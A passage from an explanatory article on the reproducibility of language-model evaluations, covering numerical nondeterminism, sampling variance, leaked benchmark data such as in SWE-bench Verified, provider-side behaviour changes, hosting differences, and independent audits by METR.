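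FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues also offer a version that stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and is almost as stable.

Gond and colleagues reduce the overhead in another way, by doing extra computation only for requests that need exact repetition. Their system, LLM-42, first generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recomputes recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size so that the order of additions never changes. If the recomputed tokens match, the system releases them. If one differs, the system keeps the recomputed token, discards everything after it and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed a correction.

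In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed exact repetition, the ordinary software produced 931 tokens per second. Batch-invariant mode reduced this by 56 percent to 415, because all 11 requests had to use the slower method. LLM-42 produced 911. The loss from batch invariance was smaller on eight larger workloads, between 24 and 36 percent. Even when every request needed exact repetition, LLM-42 was faster than batch-invariant mode on seven of those eight. Gond and colleagues ran these tests on a single model with 8 billion weights.

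### What randomness does to a score

Developers often run models above temperature 0, where the program draws each token at random according to its probability. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 questions, independently of the others. The number it solves then has a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.7 questions, and the score varies accordingly:

2.74 / 30 ≈ 9.1 percentage points

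A model with a 50 percent chance of solving each of 30 questions could score about 41 percent in one run and 59 in the next without any change in its ability. If it always solved 15 of the questions and never the other 15, it would have the same average but score the same in every run, so the average alone is not enough to predict how much scores will vary. The standard deviation of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so here it falls from 9.1 points for one run to 2.3 for 16 and 1.1 for 64.

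Higher precision helps less when tokens are sampled above temperature 0 than at temperature 0. Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 runs on AIME 2024 in each of several setups, and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the averages varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37). Random draws alone could have produced both figures. Batching may still slightly shift the odds of drawing a given token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that batching noticeably changes token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but hardly affects those near 0 or 1.

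Repeating a test on the same questions does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports three runs of one model at temperature 0, with standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task measured. It warns against using that figure to decide whether two models differ, because the choice of test items contributes far more uncertainty. The seed mattered more than the questions in the results on adapted models because those models were retrained for each run, whereas here the same model was tested again. An error bar is informative only if its author says which sources of variation it covers, as called for in the NeurIPS checklist.

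An average score may also be the wrong measure for someone who relies on a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. All five reached 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough, so they could generally answer the questions but did not do so every time.

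Repetition alone explains some of this drop. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of answering correctly on each try would get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The questions were also unusually likely to cause errors, because each family was based on a question that at least one of five models had gotten wrong in testing. The result therefore cannot show how often these models fail on easy questions in general, but it does show how much less reliable a model can be over repeated tries than its single-try score suggests.

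### When identical outputs are worth having

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes stability across repeated runs of one prompt from stability across irrelevant changes to the prompt. Batch invariance would not have removed the differences between variants, because a server can return the same answer to one wording every time and still answer differently when someone rephrases the question.

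In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to deterministic output as a default. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and that anyone who sees only one of them will misjudge the model's abilities and risks. They are right about testing for rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester needs about 3,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With deterministic output, repeating the test would not help because every try would return the same answer.

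But this is an argument against relying on a single answer, not against exact repetition. Gond and colleagues describe software that draws tokens at random but repeats the same draw whenever it is given the same seed. A tester can use 3,000 seeds to get varied answers, then reproduce the dangerous one exactly to study it.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose controlling only the differences that affect what happens next. Two programs written by an AI agent may contain different code and still behave the same in every way that matters to the company. Under their proposal, the company defines the relevant properties in advance, such as test results, new dependencies and security findings, and accepts only work that passes a fixed check. This is less demanding than making every token repeatable, and it suits tasks with many acceptable answers.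 It protects people subject to a decision less well, because a check may accept more than one outcome, as Mandl and colleagues acknowledge. If a bank's check only confirms that a loan decision is complete and cites a permitted reason, both an approval and a refusal could pass.

Many runs with error bars are usually better than one repeatable run for comparing models or methods. Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs above temperature 0 and reporting the average accuracy, average answer length and error bars. They recommend using FP32 if a team can do only a single run at temperature 0. Comparing training methods also requires training with each method several times, because testing one trained model repeatedly doesn't show how a second training would have turned out.

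Exact repetition is most useful to someone investigating a particular output. A programmer looking for a fault needs to reproduce it on demand, and a company testing an update needs to know that any change in output came from the update. Exact repetition can also help in reinforcement learning on a model's own answers. Thinking Machines Lab found that small numerical differences between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model on them could make training collapse. Either making the two match exactly or applying a standard statistical correction prevented this.

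A bank that has to account for refusing an applicant in March can use its output log to establish what its system decided. If the applicant asks whether a higher income would have changed the answer, the bank has to rerun the case with only the income altered. This test requires a system that always gives the same output for the same input. On an ordinary server, a different answer might come from the new income or from how busy the server was.

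## Leaked test data and the difficulty of checking closed models

A model's score can be the same on every rerun and still overstate what the model can do. A common cause is leaked test questions or answers. Leakage is especially hard for outsiders to confirm in a closed model, because the developer does not publish the weights and outsiders can use the model only through its provider, if at all.

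### How answers reach a model

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which may include a published benchmark, forum discussions of its questions, or the documents the questions came from.

In smaller studies, leakage often comes from a faulty split between training and test data. If a hospital has five scans of each patient and a researcher divides the scans at random, most patients end up in both sets, and the model may learn to recognize patients instead of the disease. Researchers can also leak information without copying test items into the training data. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of research on cancer biomarkers, mentions choosing the input variables too early, including data from later points in time, and tuning a model's settings on its test scores.

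A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test, even if its training data did not include them. For example, an agent asked to fix an old bug in a public codebase might find the developers' own fix.

Suppose a model can really solve 60 percent of the kind of question in a benchmark. A fifth of the questions have leaked, and it answers all of those correctly:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

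An independent team that reruns the benchmark will get 68 percent again and will think it has confirmed the original conclusion. But the model scores 60 percent on a fresh test of equal difficulty, so the conclusion does not hold. Another model with a true ability of 65 percent and no leaked questions would score lower than this one on the old test but higher on the new one. Leakage also inflates the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. The same leak adds eight points to the score of a model with a true ability of 60 percent, but only two points if the true ability is 90 percent.

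Leakage was a problem before today's language models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed fields that had adopted machine learning and found leakage in 17 of them, affecting 294 papers. They also reanalyzed research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had appeared to be far better than traditional statistics, and found that once the errors were corrected, these models did not perform substantively better than decades-old methods. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, adds that nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan count a finding as reproducible only if the data were analyzed correctly, so by their definition a result affected by leakage is not reproducible even when anyone can run the code and get the same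 number.

### Detecting leakage

The most direct check for leaked test data is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Only someone with access to the training data can do this, which for a closed model usually means the developer. The search also misses paraphrased or translated questions.

Outsiders can instead write new questions that match the old ones in type and difficulty, and see if the model does worse on them. They don't need the training data for this, only enough questions. In the example above, with 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions, the standard deviation of the gap from chance alone would be about two points, so an eight-point gap would be unlikely to be luck. With 100 of each, the standard deviation would be nearly seven points, and the gap could easily be luck. A gap may also mean that the new questions are harder.

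Altering the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, and it doesn't require the training data either. A tester can change the numbers in a mathematics problem or shuffle the options in a multiple-choice question, and a model that has memorized the original answer will tend to get the altered question wrong. But rewording can also lower a model's score on questions it has never seen, so a drop on altered questions is weaker evidence of leakage than a drop on well-matched new ones.

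A tester can also ask the model to recite the test. If the model supplies a passage that nobody could guess, it has almost certainly seen that passage, but it may also have learned from questions it fails to recite. None of these methods will reveal whether an agent looked up the answers during the test, so a tester needs the log of its searches to check for that.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

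SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that became a standard test for frontier models. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model must change the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies tests it is not shown. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and later stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

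Experienced engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Many of the tests required details that the problem did not mention, such as the name of a function. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6 percent on the benchmark, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem did not call for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the project had introduced that parameter. If leakage explained all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score.

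OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem over 15 turns. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them while questioning the models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints. The evidence that leakage occurred is convincing, and OpenAI obtained it without searching anyone's training data. But OpenAI did not report how many problems had leaked, so nobody can work out what the scores would have been without leakage.

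OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. One of OpenAI's two reviews classed 200 of these tasks as broken, leaving 531 sound ones. A score of 80.3 percent means passing 587 tasks, so the top model must have passed at least 56 that the review classed as broken. This does not prove that the model had seen the answers, because some of the tests were too lenient.

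### What outsiders can repeat with a closed model

Outsiders can send a closed model the same questions and compare the answers, but they cannot repeat its training. Developers of closed frontier models keep many of the necessary ingredients secret, and Li and colleagues noted that few outsiders could afford to repeat it anyway.

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposes that developers make training exactly repeatable, so that the same inputs always produce identical weights. Some free software projects already do this for ordinary programs. This is stricter than reproducibility, but an exact match would be very strong evidence that the developer described the training truthfully, and outsiders could then search the declared data for test questions.

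Even repeating a test requires knowing the evaluation settings, meaning the prompt, tools, number of tries, token budget and scoring rule. For example, a model with an even chance of solving each problem on each try will score about 50 percent with one try per problem, but about 94 percent (1 − 0.5⁴) with four tries if one success is enough. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "94 percent" cannot repeat or interpret the result. Developers often leave out some of these settings when they announce scores. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gives more detail than most in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It reports 98.4 percent on the mathematics test AIME 2025 as an average over 32 tries at temperature 1.0, with a limit of 98,304 tokens.

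Once a provider retires a closed model, outsiders cannot repeat any test of it. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model.

### When the same model behaves differently

A provider can alter how a product behaves without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it released a faulty update that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which later turned out to lower performance by 3 percent on one evaluation. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by April 20.

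People who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected. A study from those weeks that names only "Claude Opus 4.6" therefore leaves readers unsure which behavior it measured. Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints at first, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered. Users with good records could detect the problem more easily. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files and found that reasoning depth had measurably declined. It also quotes a user who objected that Anthropic had published benchmark scores obtained with one system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) and then changed the prompt.

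Results can change even when researchers test a model through its API. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's servers degraded answers from several Claude models, including through the API. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one bug affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic's public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the problem with that model back to August 5. A researcher who tested the model in July and again on August 31 could have seen its score fall, with no way to find out why.

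Open weights do not guarantee consistent behavior, because each company that hosts a model runs it with its own software and settings. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares hosts of its Kimi K2 models by sending each of them 4,000 requests. It examines tool calls, the structured messages with which a model asks to use another program, such as a search engine. Moonshot first tested its own service repeatedly to see how much the results varied by chance. Agreement between runs on when to call a tool averaged 84 percent and never fell below 82.7, so the company accepts 80 percent or more from other hosts. These are some of its results for one version of Kimi K2 from November 2025:

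| Host or software | Tool calls | Share with a valid format | Agreement with Moonshot on when to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the causes in one case. vLLM is free software for running models, and the first attempt to run Kimi K2 on it produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The main fault was that vLLM left out a marker that tells the model to begin its reply. After this and other repairs, the number rose to 1,007. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents these with an extra program that vLLM lacked, so the official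 results depended on more than the published weights.

### Substitutes for full reproduction

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a pinned version, which the provider promises not to change, and by publishing a log of every prompt, setting and answer. Others can then recompute the score, look for signs that an agent found the answers online, and test the same version again later. But pinning the weights would not have prevented the server bugs of 2025. Publishing the log also exposes the test questions, which may end up in the next model's training data.

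Users cannot currently confirm that an answer came from the pinned model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a service that routes requests could secretly substitute another model to save money. The company's prototype, FlashProve, generates a cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, proving every answer in a test that normally costs $1,000 would cost roughly $70,000 to $95,000. Proving a random one percent of the answers would cost under $1,000 and would probably expose frequent substitution. These proofs cannot show that the model had never seen the test.

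Some developers let outside evaluators see internal evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. One measure behind this conclusion ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analyzed the data.

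METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By METR's own account, the material often had several plausible interpretations, so another team might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they cannot examine the redacted evidence themselves and have to trust METR's reading of it.

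Access of this kind is still valuable, because an evaluator can catch differences between a company's public and private accounts. Anthropic reported publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also found that the evidence in the company's February report, including a small staff survey, did not adequately support the conclusion.

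Redactions are not always this extensive. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study in early 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. But an evaluator who needs a company's permission has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Giving a second, independent team the same confidential data would test METR's conclusions better, without publishing the data.

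Readers can check some results without access to the model. If a model outputs the factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check the answer. If a mathematical proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a small program can verify each step no matter who or what wrote it. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced result. The check also doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much people helped, or whether the model could do it again, so it doesn't settle claims about the model's ability.

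### How much developers should disclose

European rules call for reproducible evaluations, though mostly for the benefit of regulators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the models that pose the greatest risks, commits signatories to rigorous, reproducible evaluations. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is close to a rerun of type R4 in Gundersen's scheme. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary.

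Developers have serious reasons for withholding some things. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could speed up other AI developers, which would hurt the company commercially and might make the technology advance faster than people can make it safe. Published weights let anyone remove a model's safeguards. Hatta notes that training data may contain personal information or copyrighted work that a developer has no right to redistribute. Secrecy can also protect a test, and OpenAI now favors privately written benchmarks because models cannot train on unpublished questions.

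The case for disclosure is that customers, governments and other researchers act on these claims, and a developer with a commercial interest in a high score should not be the only one able to check it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a redaction was commercially necessary without seeing the redacted material.

These reasons for secrecy are much stronger for weights and training methods than for evaluation settings. A competitor learns little from the number of tries or the token limit, and Moonshot publishes both. Where a prompt or test set is sensitive, a developer can give it to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Announcing each change to a system prompt, as the Claude Code user asked, would take a provider almost no effort and would let researchers know when their earlier measurements were out of date.
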